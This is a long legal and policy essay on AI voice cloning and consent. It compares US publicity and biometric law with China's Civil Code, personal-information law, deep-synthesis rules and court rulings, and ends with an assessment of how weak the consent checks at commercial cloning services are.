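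A poor clone can still identify someone through its context. Noonan relied on *Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds*, in which a cigarette commercial showed a racing driver whose face viewers couldn't make out. Some recognised him from the markings on his car, and that was enough to identify him. A mediocre copy of the host's voice could identify her in the same way if it opened with her show's usual greeting over her theme music.

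Coincidence is a good defence under *Midler*, which requires deliberate imitation, but companies often leave evidence of intent. Both singers were helped by evidence that the agencies had first approached them or had auditioned others against their records. ChatGPT's "Sky" voice raised a similar suspicion of deliberate imitation in 2024, because OpenAI had asked the actress Scarlett Johansson to voice the product and she had declined. OpenAI said that Sky was another actress speaking in her natural voice, and withdrew it. Cloning can make intent easier to prove, since a reference sample of the imitated person's voice on a company's server is better evidence than a producer's memory of what he told a singer.

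Blending several voices makes recognition less likely. A developer can average speaker embeddings and generate speech from the result. If two embeddings of equal length have a cosine similarity of *c*, the similarity of their average to each of them is:

√((1 + *c*) / 2)

The two women in the earlier invented example had a similarity of 4/9, so an equal blend of their voices would score 0.85 against each. That is above the example's 0.70 threshold, so software would accept the blend as either woman. If a developer equally blends *n* voices whose embeddings have zero similarity, the score against each is 1/√*n*, which is 0.71 for two voices and 0.32 for ten. Real voices are usually somewhat similar, and listeners don't hear exactly what software measures, but a blend of two people may sound like one of them, while a blend of ten probably won't.

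The people whose voices went into the larger blend have no publicity claim, even if the developer used their recordings without asking, because no listener would recognise them. The same is true of nearly everyone whose speech helped train a general voice model. If consent law protects them at all, it has to do so when a developer collects their data.

Musicians are testing the boundary between voice and style in a proposed class action in Massachusetts. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports that the singer Jason Isbell and others accuse Suno of exploiting their identities. According to The Tokyo Ticker, the musicians say that a user can type an artist's name and receive songs, descriptions and cover art that evoke the artist, while Suno says that typing a name is the user's act, that it replaces names with descriptions of genre and that nobody owns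 a style.

Under *Waits*, Isbell has a stronger case against Suno if his fans believe that he is singing than if the songs merely remind listeners of him. The musicians also object to the use of their names, and that claim doesn't depend on how the songs sound. On 25 November 2026 the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss, but only because the musicians had filed a new complaint the day before, so Suno can raise the same arguments again.

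### Ordinary people and private uses

The *Midler* rule protects only widely known voices, which would exclude most people. Sections 50 and 51 in New York, section 3344 in California and the laws of Tennessee and Illinois do not require fame, and Lehrman and Sage were recognisable mainly to friends, colleagues and clients. A podcast guest whose clone advertises a product could sue under whichever of these statutes applied.

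A private person may not find it worthwhile to sue. If nobody would have paid for her endorsement, its market value is close to nothing. The minimum damages are $750 under California's Section 3344 and $1,000 under Illinois law. California also makes the losing side pay the winner's legal fees, so if she lost she could owe far more than she had hoped to gain. Waits's award for distress was twice the value of his services, which suggests that a badly humiliated private person might recover something substantial, but his distress came largely from appearing to be a hypocrite before a large public.

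Noncommercial uses often fall entirely outside the right of publicity. New York's sections 50 and 51 would not cover a call like the cloned Biden call, which advertised nothing, or a former partner who clones the host's voice to embarrass her in front of friends. The newer laws in Tennessee and Illinois extend beyond advertising, but they still apply to copies that someone makes available to the public. A fraudster who telephones the host's mother in the host's voice reaches only one person. Fraud law fits that case better, and it would apply even if the host had let him use her voice.

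### Free speech

In *Midler*, Noonan wrote that the First Amendment protects a use whose purpose is "informative or cultural", but not one that merely exploits the person. The Tennessee and Illinois statutes include exceptions for news, commentary, satire, parody and similar uses. Lovo did not raise a free-speech defence at this stage, so Oetken had no reason to consider one.

The defence is easiest to apply at the extremes. A comedian who makes a cloned senator recite the senator's broken promises is commenting on the senator, whereas a mattress company is not commenting on the host whose voice it clones. Lehmann's case fell in between because the YouTuber's videos were political and he claimed they were satire. The Berlin judges rejected the satire claim because he was not satirising Lehmann, but using a famous voice to attract viewers to his opinions and his shop.

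California courts also ask whether a work transforms a celebrity's likeness by adding significant creative elements. This test fits voice clones badly because a faithful clone adds nothing to the voice, though its script may be entirely original. If the script counts, almost any clone that speaks new words could pass, but if only the voice counts, a clever parody could fail because its imitation was good. A court would probably look at the whole work, so the outcome would depend on facts that a cloning service cannot know when a user uploads a sample.

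### What a performer has agreed to

Many people have signed something that covers their recordings, and in *Lehrman* the details of the terms mattered. Fiverr's standard terms let a buyer of voice-over work use it forever and for any purpose except commercials, radio, television and internet advertising. Rights for promoting a product cost extra, and Lovo had not paid for them. The actors' messages narrowed the permission further, to research or internal use.

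Without those messages, a buyer could have argued that "any purpose" included making a clone, provided nobody used the clone in an advertisement. Sage and Lehrman protected themselves by asking a question that most freelancers selling a $400 recording in 2019 would not have thought to ask.

Three states now limit what such clauses can do. Under section 927 of California's Labor Code, in force since January 2025, a clause in a contract for personal or professional services is unenforceable against the performer if it meets all of these conditions:

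- It allows a digital replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- It does not give a reasonably specific description of how the replica will be used.
- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated clearly stated terms for the replica nor a union agreement that covers digital replicas.

New York and Illinois have adopted rules similar to California's. California's rule covers new performances by a replica from 2025 onwards, so it can apply to a clause that the host signed in 2010, when neither she nor her network had cloning in mind.

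A vague clause can still bind a host if her lawyer negotiated it. The rule also does not increase her bargaining power. A network can describe the replica precisely, including the weather reports and sponsors' messages it will read, and hire only hosts who sign.

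## China's separate-consent rule

Illinois regulates the collection of the podcast host's voiceprint, and publicity law regulates what somebody does with the finished clip. Chinese regulators have written a rule for the step between these, when a user asks a service to make the copy. The service must prompt the user to get the host's separate consent. Two broader laws underlie the rule, and judges have mostly relied on those laws when people sue over clones.

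### The laws behind the rule

The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, treats biometric data as sensitive, like medical records and bank accounts. An organisation may process sensitive data only if it has a specific purpose and a real need. It must tell the person why it needs the data and how the processing may affect them, and get their separate consent. A single tick accepting the terms of service, the privacy policy and the copying of a voice would not be enough. The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, had taken a similar approach in its 2021 rules on face recognition. Mondaq notes that those rules confirmed that facial information is biometric and set out when consent to processing it is valid. Under the rules, consent is not valid if a company bundles it with other permissions.

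The law protects information about an "identified or identifiable" person, which raises a version of the question Illinois courts ask about voiceprints. Under a draft guide from the national cybersecurity standards committee, a person is broadly identifiable if someone could distinguish her from everyone else in a group, according to *China Data Protection and Cybersecurity*, the law firm Bird & Bird's review of 2025. A speaker embedding that singles out the host among 200 callers would probably pass that test, even without her name attached.

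A developer that trains on podcasts may not need consent. The law lets an organisation process information that a person has made public, within a reasonable scope, unless she has objected. The organisation still needs her consent if the processing would significantly affect her rights. Training a general model on thousands of voices might be within a reasonable scope, but offering strangers a copy of one host's voice almost certainly isn't.

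The Civil Code, in force since January 2021, protects a person's likeness against everyone, including private individuals. WIPO (2025), a case summary the World Intellectual Property Organization published for a judges' forum, reproduces the relevant articles. Article 1019 forbids anyone to produce, use or publish a person's likeness without their consent, unless the law provides otherwise. It also forbids forging a likeness with information technology. Article 1023 extends the protection to voices, with any necessary adjustments.

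Because Article 1019 covers production as well as publication, a person can in principle sue over an unpublished clone. She doesn't have to be famous, as Bette Midler had to be, or show that the clone was used in advertising. The article also bars a portrait's copyright owner from publishing it without the sitter's consent. A photographer who owns a picture of the host therefore can't rely on the copyright alone to sell it to an advertiser. A Beijing court later applied similar reasoning to sound recordings.

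### What Article 14 requires

The consent rule for cloning is in the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese regulators' term for generating or altering media with AI. In AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), an English translation in a public archive of AI laws, Article 14 first requires developers to follow the law on personal information if their training data includes any. Developers already had that duty, so Article 14 gives the host no new right against a company that trains on her episodes.

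A service that lets users edit biometric information such as faces and voices must "prompt the users of the deep synthesis service to notify the individuals" and to obtain their "independent consent". Other translators render the same Chinese term as "separate consent".

Suppose someone uploads 20 seconds of a podcast host's voice to a Chinese voice-cloning app. Article 14 requires the app to show him a notice telling him to inform her and get her consent. It doesn't require the app to ask for her name, contact her, obtain a recording in which she agrees, or turn him away if he ignores the notice. A pop-up with a button marked "I have permission" seems to be enough, and the app doesn't have to check whether he asked her.

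The word "editing" creates a further difficulty. Article 15, on security assessments, covers tools for "generating or editing" faces and voices, but Article 14 mentions only editing. A text-to-speech service could argue that it generates new speech in the host's voice and edits nothing. A regulator would probably reject this argument, because it would exempt the most common way of cloning a voice. The regulators also widened the rule while drafting it. The 2022 draft that DigiChina translated applied to services with "significant" editing functions, but the final version dropped "significant", so a service can't avoid the rule by calling its changes minor.

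On an ordinary reading of the rule, a user who swaps one person's face for another's is editing both people's information, so he should ask both for consent. A Beijing court has since protected someone whose face an app had removed, although it relied on the general law rather than this rule.

Article 14 calls for users to obtain consent "in accordance with law", so their duty to obtain it comes mainly from the Personal Information Protection Law. That law exempts individuals who handle personal information for personal or family affairs. A man who clones his brother's voice for a birthday message probably doesn't need separate consent under that law, though he may still need consent under the Civil Code.

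The harder legal question is whether the prompt satisfies the service's own duties. A cloning service that computes an embedding from the host's voice on its servers itself processes her sensitive data. On a strict reading, it needs her separate consent whatever it has told the user. The service could reply that it acts on the user's instructions, and that regulators would not have asked for a mere prompt if the service already needed her consent. The strict reading is more persuasive when the user is a private individual whom the law exempts, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for the processing. The law also makes an organisation that infringes someone's rights pay for the damage unless it can prove it was not at fault, so a service whose only record is a ticked box would have a weak defence.

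### Identity checks and security assessments

Several other duties that the Provisions impose on services make an abusive user easier to find. Under Article 9, a service must verify each user's real identity through a mobile number, an identity card, a company registration code or the state's online identity system, and it may not let unverified users publish. The rule doesn't identify the host, but by identifying the stranger it would help with a problem she would face in Chicago, where she may never find out who made the clone.

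Article 10 requires the service to review users' uploads and the software's output, by machine or by hand, and to keep logs. If it finds illegal material, it must act on it, report it to the authorities and, where appropriate, restrict or close the user's account. Article 12 requires a complaints channel with published time limits for replies. A review of uploads could in theory detect that a sample belongs to a well-known broadcaster, but not whether she agreed to its use.

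Article 15 requires any company that offers tools for generating or editing faces or voices to carry out a security assessment, either itself or through a professional body. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also register with the authorities, and app stores must check that the services they carry have completed these steps. The duties extend to "technical supporters", the companies that supply a service's technology, so an app can't avoid them by using another company's model. None of these assessments requires evidence that the people whose faces or voices are used have consented.

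Separate provisions on labelling require a service to mark what it generates.

### The voice actor and the five companies

The Beijing Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes, issued China's first judgment on an AI-cloned voice on 23 April 2024. Its *Typical Cases Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the dispute. A voice actor named Yin found videos on several popular apps that used her voice, although she had not recorded them. She traced the voice to a text-to-speech product and sued the five companies through which it had passed.

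| Company | Its part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Media company | Had hired Yin to make recordings, owned the copyright in them and gave the audio to the software company | Liable for damages |
| Software company | Built the text-to-speech voice from a single one of her recordings and sold it | Liable for damages and had to apologise |
| Cloud platform | Hosted the sale | No damages |
| Reseller | Bought the product for the app company | No damages |
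| App company | Connected the voice to its own platform, unmodified, and offered it to users | Had to apologise, but no damages |

The media company and the software company argued that they had permission because the media company owned the recordings and had signed a data agreement with the software company. The judges held that rights in a recording do not include the right to let others clone the speaker's voice. Yin had not given informed consent, so the companies' contract could not authorize the cloning. Unlike the actors who sued Lovo, Yin did not need a message that supported her case, because the judges treated permission to clone her voice as hers alone to give.

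The court asked whether the general public, or the public in the relevant field, could connect the clone with Yin by its timbre, intonation and pronunciation. The judges accepted recognition by people who had heard the voice repeatedly or over a long time, and did not require listeners to recognise it at once. They listened to the synthetic voice in court and found it highly consistent with hers. It also helped Yin that the software company had used only her voice, which ruled out chance or a blend of voices as the reason for the resemblance.

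Yin had asked for 600,000 yuan. The court ordered the media company and the software company to pay 250,000 yuan, about $35,000, after considering the price of similar products and how often people had played the voice. According to WIPO, the app company did not have to pay damages because it did not know that the voice was unauthorised and had paid a reasonable price for it. It still had to apologise in writing, because a Chinese court can order an apology for infringing a personality right even if the infringer was not at fault. In Berlin, by contrast, the YouTuber who had obtained Manfred Lehmann's cloned voice from a software provider had to pay the licence fee.

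The result suggests that the businesses closest to the speaker are responsible for asking for her consent, while companies further along the chain can rely on a seller who appears legitimate. This spares small app makers an investigation they could not carry out, but it also gives buyers little reason to ask for the speaker's signed consent. All the legislation that WIPO lists for the case comes from the Civil Code. The recordings had passed between businesses under contracts, and a prompt to the app's users would not have reached any of the people who decided to clone Yin.

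### Who has to recognise the voice

A court in Chengdu reached the opposite result eight months later. According to Marks & Clerk, an intellectual property firm, a professional voice actor complained that a voice called "Meng Shuai" in an app called Super Voice sounded like his. He submitted four software comparisons that put the similarity between 88% and 95%. The app company submitted two that put it at about 65% and 63%. The company said it had built the voice from open-source or licensed data and had not cloned anyone.

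The Chengdu judges listened to the samples and noticed a resemblance, but did not think the general public would connect the synthetic voice with the actor. They gave no weight to his software reports and said he should tolerate "similarity of voices within reasonable limits". They also did not make the company disclose its training data, so nobody established whether his recordings were in it.

Marks & Clerk argue that the court should have accepted the reports as objective evidence and asked whether people in the industry, such as advertisers, could recognise him. The second criticism is stronger, because few members of the public can identify a working voice actor. The Chengdu test would therefore confine the right to celebrities, a limit the Civil Code does not contain. The reports are less conclusive than the firm suggests. Similarity percentages depend on the software and the samples,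 as the gap between the two sides' figures shows, and a score of 90% means little unless the court knows how high two strangers with similar voices score.

The burden of proof matters more than either criticism. Yin's case was easy to prove because the software company admitted using only her recordings. The actor in Chengdu could not see the company's data, much as David Greene can't see how Google made the NotebookLM host. If speakers must prove copying and developers may keep their sources secret, the developers that do so have less reason to ask for consent.

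On 26 May 2025, the Supreme People's Court endorsed the Beijing ruling by including Yin's case in a set of "typical cases" marking five years since the adoption of the Civil Code. In *China's Supreme People's Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical*, the US patent law firm Schwegman interprets this as a signal to lower courts to follow the ruling. On 12 June, the court released another set, on personality rights online. Two of its six cases involve AI misuse, according to China Justice Observer's *SPC Releases Typical Cases on AI Voice, Face-Swapping & Cyberbullying* (2025). Typical cases are not binding, so a court can still apply the stricter test.

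### An expert who never endorsed the books

The Beijing Internet Court applied its broader test again in a case about advertising. Li, an expert on education and parenting, found in 2024 that an online shop was using videos that combined footage of Li's lectures with a cloned voice to sell family-education books. A livestream salesperson had posted the videos for the shop. The judges thought Li's reputation in the field made viewers of such videos especially likely to connect the voice with Li.

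The shop argued in effect that the salesperson was responsible, but the judges held the shop jointly liable. It profited from the videos, and the platform's rules gave it the power to review them. The videos' heavy use of Li's face and voice should have alerted it to the risk. It therefore had a duty to check whether Li had agreed, but it did not. The court ordered it to apologise and pay for Li's losses and legal costs.

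The judgment required the bookseller to check that consent existed, while Article 14 only requires a cloning service to tell its user to get it. The difference may be because the shop could see the finished advertisement, which featured a recognisable expert in its own line of business, whereas a service receives an anonymous sample. But services that review uploads, as Article 10 requires, can also see obvious warning signs, and a future claimant could use the reasoning in Li's case against them.

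### Faces that an app removed, altered or added

On 20 June 2024 the Beijing Internet Court decided two cases about a face-swapping app, according to Taylor Wessing (2024), an international law firm. One claimant, Liao, made popular short videos in historical costume. The app's operator replaced Liao's face with another person's and turned the videos into templates, in which paying users could put their own faces on Liao's body.

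The judges found no infringement of Liao's likeness. They reasoned that viewers would recognise the person whose face now appeared, and that make-up, costume, lighting and camera cuts can be separated from an individual. The Ninth Circuit had ruled more favourably for the racing driver whom fans recognised by the markings on his car.

Liao won on the personal information claim instead. To make a template, the software had to take the original video, analyse the facial features and expressions in it and fuse them with a new photograph. This processed Liao's facial information without consent. The operator pointed out that another company supplied the face-swapping technology, but the operator was still liable because it had chosen to use the videos in this way. The court ordered a written apology and compensation.

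This is the closest Chinese counterpart to a BIPA claim, because it depends on what the software extracted rather than on what an audience recognised. It also shows why having both kinds of rule protects more people. Likeness law alone would have given Liao no remedy, and under Illinois law Liao would have faced the question from *Zellmer* of whether data that existed only briefly could identify anyone.

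Another judgment concerned Sun and Cheng, two members of a photography chat group. Sun used AI software to turn Cheng's profile photograph into a cartoon in revealing clothes and posted it to the group. When Cheng objected, Sun sent more pictures privately, some with a deformed body. The judges held that the group post infringed Cheng's rights to likeness and reputation, because members could recognize Cheng from the picture and the conversation. They also held that the private messages violated Cheng's dignity, although nobody else had seen them. American publicity law would rarely cover such messages.

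Cases now also concern commercial entertainment. Cao (2026) reports in *Beijing Internet Court sides with actress in AI dispute* that two companies had to apologise publicly and compensate an actress after her face appeared on a character in a short drama and viewers believed she was in it.

### The Supreme People's Court's Opinion

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first document on AI disputes, an Opinion of 24 articles. CCTV News's *Supreme People's Court Clarifies Rules for "AI Face-Swap and Voice-Imitation" Cases* (2026) reports its main rules. Anyone who uses AI to process a person's name or image without consent, and uses or publishes a recognisable digital figure of that person, infringes their rights. It is also an infringement to use a person's voice as training material without consent and generate a recognisable synthetic voice that imitates its timbre,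 intonation and pronunciation.

Those three features come from the test in Yin's case, which suggests that the court prefers Beijing's approach to Chengdu's. But the rule as CCTV News reports it leaves open who must recognise the voice, so a defendant can still argue that the general public must. The rule also links training to imitation, so the podcast host would have a claim if a company used her recordings to copy her voice. Her guest, whose hour of speech slightly adjusted the parameters of a model that never imitates him, would have to rely on the Personal Information Protection Law.

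Zhao notes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that the Opinion leaves questions about model training unsettled. According to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People’s Congress & the Supreme People’s Court* (2026), the drafters set aside the fair use of training data, a copyright question, because they could not agree on it. The same blog describes the Opinion as a policy document. The court chose that form over a judicial interpretation, which is more durable but takes longer to draft.

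The Opinion also lets people other than the person cloned sue. According to Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination*, courts will support punitive damages for consumers defrauded by a fake celebrity endorsement. The people who bought the parenting books could have sued the shop even if Li had never heard about the videos. Relatives can sue over an unauthorised replica of a dead person if it harms that person's name, likeness or reputation.

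Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) adds that users can be liable for deliberately inducing a system to generate infringing material, and providers for ignoring a notice. A victim can ask for an injunction before trial when waiting would cause harm that is hard to repair. Xinhua's example is someone whose altered face appears in false sexual claims. These remedies come after a clone exists, but an injunction might halt its spread within days.

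### What regulators do

The Deep Synthesis Provisions set no fines, and Article 22 leaves punishment to other laws. The 2022 draft would have allowed fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for some breaches, but it also left breaches of the consent clause to existing law. The most powerful of those laws is the Personal Information Protection Law, under which a serious breach can cost a company 50 million yuan or 5% of its previous year's turnover.

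Regulators usually take milder action. Bird & Bird report that in 2025 national and local authorities issued notices about nearly 4,000 apps, mini-programs (small apps that run inside larger ones) and software kits that had mishandled personal information. The main complaints were excessive collection, unnecessary permissions and personalised content that users couldn't turn off. Officials interviewed companies, set deadlines for corrections and removed some of the apps that failed to comply. The total covers apps of every kind, so it is weak evidence about cloning.

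The Cyberspace Administration of China came closer with a campaign against the misuse of AI, launched in April 2025. Its targets included products that clone or edit people's voices and faces without permission, as well as unregistered chatbots and apps that undress people in photographs. By June the agency had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, but it did not say how many of them had cloned anyone. Without a breakdown, outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever punished a service merely for failing to show the Article 14 prompt.

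Newer rules add to the duties around faces and digital characters, but not all of them are in force:

- **Facial recognition measures, in force since June 2025.** Organisations that use face recognition need informed consent and must assess its impact. According to Bird & Bird, they may not make it the only way to verify someone if an alternative exists, and must register once they store the faces of 100,000 people. The measures don't cover voices and exempt the processing of faces to develop face recognition and train its algorithms. They matter to a cloning service mainly if it scans users' faces to check who they are.
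- **Measures on human-like interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026.** Guo (2026), in *New Rules on Human-like AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, describes rules for chatbots that simulate a person's character and hold emotional conversations. They forbid services to encourage dependence or manipulate users' decisions. Their main concern is the person talking to the character, not anyone it imitates.
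- **Measures on digital virtual humans, still a draft in July 2026.** The Cyberspace Administration published them on 3 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures* (2026) says that they would require separate consent before anyone processes sensitive data to model a digital human, and deletion if the person withdraws it. Biometric Update's *China’s draft rules on AI ‘virtual humans’ target biometric deepfakes* adds that they would ban the use of digital humans to defeat face or voice authentication.

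The draft on digital humans would improve on Article 14 if its final wording requires the operator itself to hold the consent, because an operator that has to produce a signed consent during an inspection will want to see one before it starts.

### The case for the rule and against it

The best argument for China's approach is that it requires consent when consent is practical to get, since a user who wants to clone the podcast host's voice knows whom to ask. The rule also applies before anyone has heard the clone and, unlike BIPA, doesn't depend on what a particular model does with her voice.

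The prompt has some value even when a user ignores it. A user who has read a notice telling him to get consent can hardly claim in court that he didn't know he needed it. The service also knows his real identity. A host in Beijing who finds a clone of herself may therefore have an identifiable defendant who can't easily plead ignorance, which a host in Chicago often lacks.

One objection is that the rule works only on honest users. An actor's agent who needs a clone for dubbing will ask for consent with or without a prompt, and a fraudster will click through the prompt without asking. The person being cloned receives no notice, so she can refuse only if the user tells her. If he uses the clone for a single phone call, she may never learn that it existed. The Beijing judgments are consistent with this objection, because the victims found out by seeing or hearing the copies, in nearly every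 case after publication.

The evidence supports the sceptics' view of Article 14 on its own, but the defenders' view of Chinese law as a whole. Yin, Li and Liao all won without having to show that a service had failed to prompt a user, because the general law treats cloning without consent as a wrong in itself, whoever does it and whatever the commercial purpose. The prompt would become much stronger if courts held that a cloning service must have the subject's consent for its own processing, since the service would then have to verify what its users told it to avoid liability.

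Even that change would not affect someone who runs a model on his own computer, because no service would prompt him, check his identity or keep a log. The Civil Code still forbids him to copy the host without her consent, but she would have to identify him without the records that the Deep Synthesis Provisions require.

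## Consent checks at cloning services and the people who avoid them

A Chinese cloning app can satisfy Article 14 by showing its user a notice. American services have mostly chosen their own checks, which range from a box that anyone can tick to a licence from the speaker's agent. A service that runs the model on its own servers is the last party that can stop the stranger from cloning the podcast host's voice.

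### Asking the user and asking the speaker

The weakest check is a box that users tick to declare that they have the right to clone a voice. Someone without that right can tick it and continue. The declaration may later help the service close the user's account or blame the user in court, but the service has not asked the person whose voice is cloned for consent.

Other services require the speaker to consent aloud. Google's Instant Custom Voice requires her to read a statement of ownership and consent. Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* lists the wording for each language, and customers may not substitute their own. The speaker also records a sample of up to ten seconds in the same surroundings as the statement. According to Google Cloud, the resulting voice cloning key is a string of text that the customer stores, and several devices can use it at once.

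The speaker consents once, and the customer can keep using the key. Her consent statement names Google but not the customer or the customer's planned use of the voice. A host who read the statement for an audiobook publisher would need a separate contract to stop the publisher from using her voice in advertisements.

Google partly makes up for this by controlling who gets the feature. Google Cloud's *Voice cloning* describes it as restricted, so customers have to request access.

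Microsoft asks for a more specific statement, in which the speaker gives her first and last name and names the company that will create and use the synthetic voice. For the professional version, Microsoft says the company name that the customer types in must match the one she spoke. That makes it harder for one company to reuse a statement recorded for another. But the statement still leaves out the purpose and the length of time, which BIPA requires in a written notice.

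OpenAI also asks for a consent recording and a short sample before it copies a voice. It asks for neither when a customer describes the desired voice in words, presumably because a description doesn't copy anyone in particular. That is usually true, but a customer can also describe a specific person's voice, as the agencies in *Midler* and *Waits* could easily have done with the singers they wanted.

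Requiring a spoken statement also excludes some people with good reasons to clone a voice. A woman who has already lost her speech to illness can't read the statement aloud, even if her family has hours of home video of her talking. A service could accept a relative's or a doctor's word instead, but dishonest users could claim the same exception.

### Comparing the voices

A recorded consent statement shows only that somebody agreed. To find out whether that was the person whose voice is being cloned, the service has to compare the statement with the reference sample, much as a bank checks a caller's voice.

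At the 0.87% equal error rate reported for the ECAPA-TDNN encoder, the software would reject about nine of every 1,000 honest customers and accept about nine of every 1,000 strangers who read the statement in their own voices. The second figure understates the risk, because a determined impostor could use a clone instead of his own voice. Zyphra's clones scored higher for similarity than genuine recordings of the same people, so a similarity score cannot show whether the speaker is a person or a clone. The service needs a separate test that a live person is speaking, and that test becomes the weakest part of the check as cloning improves.

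The comparison also creates a legal problem that a tick box avoids. Before the service knows whether the host agreed, it has to compute an embedding of her voice from the stranger's upload. If she didn't agree, the service may have collected her voiceprint without a written release. Deleting it immediately might not help, since the Ninth Circuit left that question open and BIPA makes no exception for software that checks consent.

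ElevenLabs says its "No-Go Voice" technology blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *Hi mom it's me voice cloning services demand stronger voice deepfake detection*. This protects people whose permission users would not have sought. But to block those voices, a service presumably has to keep a named template of each one, and Facebook had no comparable named template in Clayton Zellmer's case. An Illinois politician on the list could therefore argue that ElevenLabs had taken her voiceprint without her consent, even though it did so to protect her. ElevenLabs could avoid this argument by asking the people on the list to sign a release, and most would probably be glad to.

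Searching a list is also harder than comparing two recordings. Suppose it holds 500 people, and the software wrongly matches a customer to any one of them 0.87% of the time. If the errors are independent, an ordinary customer's chance of matching nobody is:

(1 − 0.0087)^500 ≈ 0.013

The service would therefore block almost 99% of its honest customers. To block only 1%, it would need a threshold strict enough that only about one comparison in 50,000 produced a false match. The software would then more often miss real samples of the people on the list, especially noisy ones.

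Nobody outside ElevenLabs knows how well its list of blocked voices works. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, sent the company a letter asking how many attempts to clone a blocked voice it had detected, how many it had stopped in time, and what success rate it estimated (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She also asked how many other clones without consent it had caught before and after the software made them. A spokesperson told Axios that the company had "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including automated and human reviews, but gave no rates (*Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, 2026). A better list wouldn't help the host, because she isn't famous enough to be on it.

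### What the testers found

For an assessment published in March 2025, the US non-profit Consumer Reports tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio with each of six voice-cloning products, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami gives the results by product.

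| Product | What it required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | A ticked box or similar declaration | No technical obstacle |
| Resemble AI | A recording made in real time | The testers got round it easily |
| Descript | A recorded consent statement | Somewhat effective, but possible to falsify |

The study was small. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the study relied partly on what the companies said about themselves, and that not all of them replied. A test with one employee's voice can't show how often Descript's check would fail. The test is better evidence about the other four companies, because a product that requires only a declaration will accept anyone's voice.

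The investigators also looked at whether the companies checked their customers' identities. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name and an email address to open an account, according to Claburn, a journalist at The Register. Descript had the best consent check of the six companies but one of the weakest identity checks. A consent check makes an unauthorised clone harder to produce, while an identity check would help the company find out afterwards who had made one.

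Other tests had similar results. Hassan's letter cites a 2024 investigation by the news outlet Proof, which found that most of eight popular platforms made little or no attempt to ensure that the people being copied had consented. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) reports a later test of Speechify alone, which law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran for a consumer group. The complaint is addressed to state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency.

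By July 2026, Speechify showed users a script for the speaker to read as well as the box to tick. Neither step stopped the students from cloning the voice of a private person or of a public figure who had not licensed his voice. They also cloned President Biden's voice from a speech and used it to generate the message from the 2024 New Hampshire robocalls. The service accepted an email address as proof of identity.

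The students wrote the complaint to persuade officials to act, but their main legal point is a good one. They argue that a safeguard that doesn't work is a deceptive practice, because a reasonable person who sees the script will assume that Speechify clones only people who have agreed. By that argument, a company that adds a token check could be legally worse off than one that openly has none. Consumer Reports had also suggested that products with minimal safeguards might break existing consumer-protection law.

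### Voices for hire

The strictest system goes through the speaker or rights holder. On ElevenLabs' *Iconic Marketplace*, customers can request a licence for a famous voice, and the company connects them with the rights holder. ElevenLabs handles the agreements and admits only verified performers and rights owners, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs opens a marketplace for iconic AI voices*.

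Many of the voices belong to dead celebrities, such as John Wayne and Judy Garland, who can't consent. ElevenLabs works with agencies that manage their estates, and it has added characters owned by the toy company Hasbro (PYMNTS, in *ElevenLabs Lets Brands Rent History’s Most Famous Voices*). When Hasbro licenses a cartoon character's voice, it is selling a property right, and the actor who performed the part may have no say. The marketplace comes much closer to consent under BIPA and Chinese law for a living star such as Michael Caine, who approves each commercial use.

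A marketplace makes it easy for honest advertisers to pay for a licence, but it does little for the podcast host. She probably couldn't get listed, and a stranger who wants her voice for free won't look for a licence.

### People who never meet a check

Anyone can also clone a voice without using a service, because models such as ZONOS3-Mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS are free to download. In 2025 Resemble AI, one of the two companies that did better in the Consumer Reports test, released an open cloning model called Chatterbox. People who download it avoid the live-recording check that customers faced on Resemble's website.

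Developers can't easily withdraw a model after releasing it. Microsoft published a speech model called VibeVoice in August 2025 and took the code down within weeks, after finding that people had used it in ways the company hadn't intended. By then others had copied the files. A developer can require consent in the licence, but it can't see whether someone running the model on their own laptop complies.

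The law may still bind that user, but someone has to find him. Users of commercial services can be almost as hard to find if they need only an email address to open an account. Requiring payment makes them easier to find. Voice cloning on Speechify, for example, starts at $19 a month, and card payments can be traced, although a criminal may use someone else's card.

Fraudsters abroad are even harder to reach. The FBI attributes much cryptocurrency investment fraud to organised groups in Southeast Asia, some of which hold trafficked people in compounds and force them to work as scammers. A judgment from a Chicago court under BIPA would have no effect on the people who run these groups. They also don't need expensive equipment, since NCC Group, a security company quoted in Hassan's letter, found in 2025 that people with limited technical and financial means could convert their speech into another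 person's voice during a live call.

Banks and investigators can sometimes intervene later, when the money moves. In 2025 an FBI team that works with banks tried to stop transfers worth $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%, according to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*. Freezing a payment works the same way whether the fraudster used a cloned voice, an actor or an email, and the bank doesn't need to know who he is.

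### What the loss figures count

People in the United States reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to the FTC (2026). That total covers all kinds of impersonation, so it doesn't show how much people lost to scams that used cloned voices.

The FBI's figures are more detailed. For 2025 its Internet Crime Complaint Center counted losses that involved AI separately for the first time:

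| Category in 2025 | Reported losses | What it shows about cloned voices |
|---|---|---|
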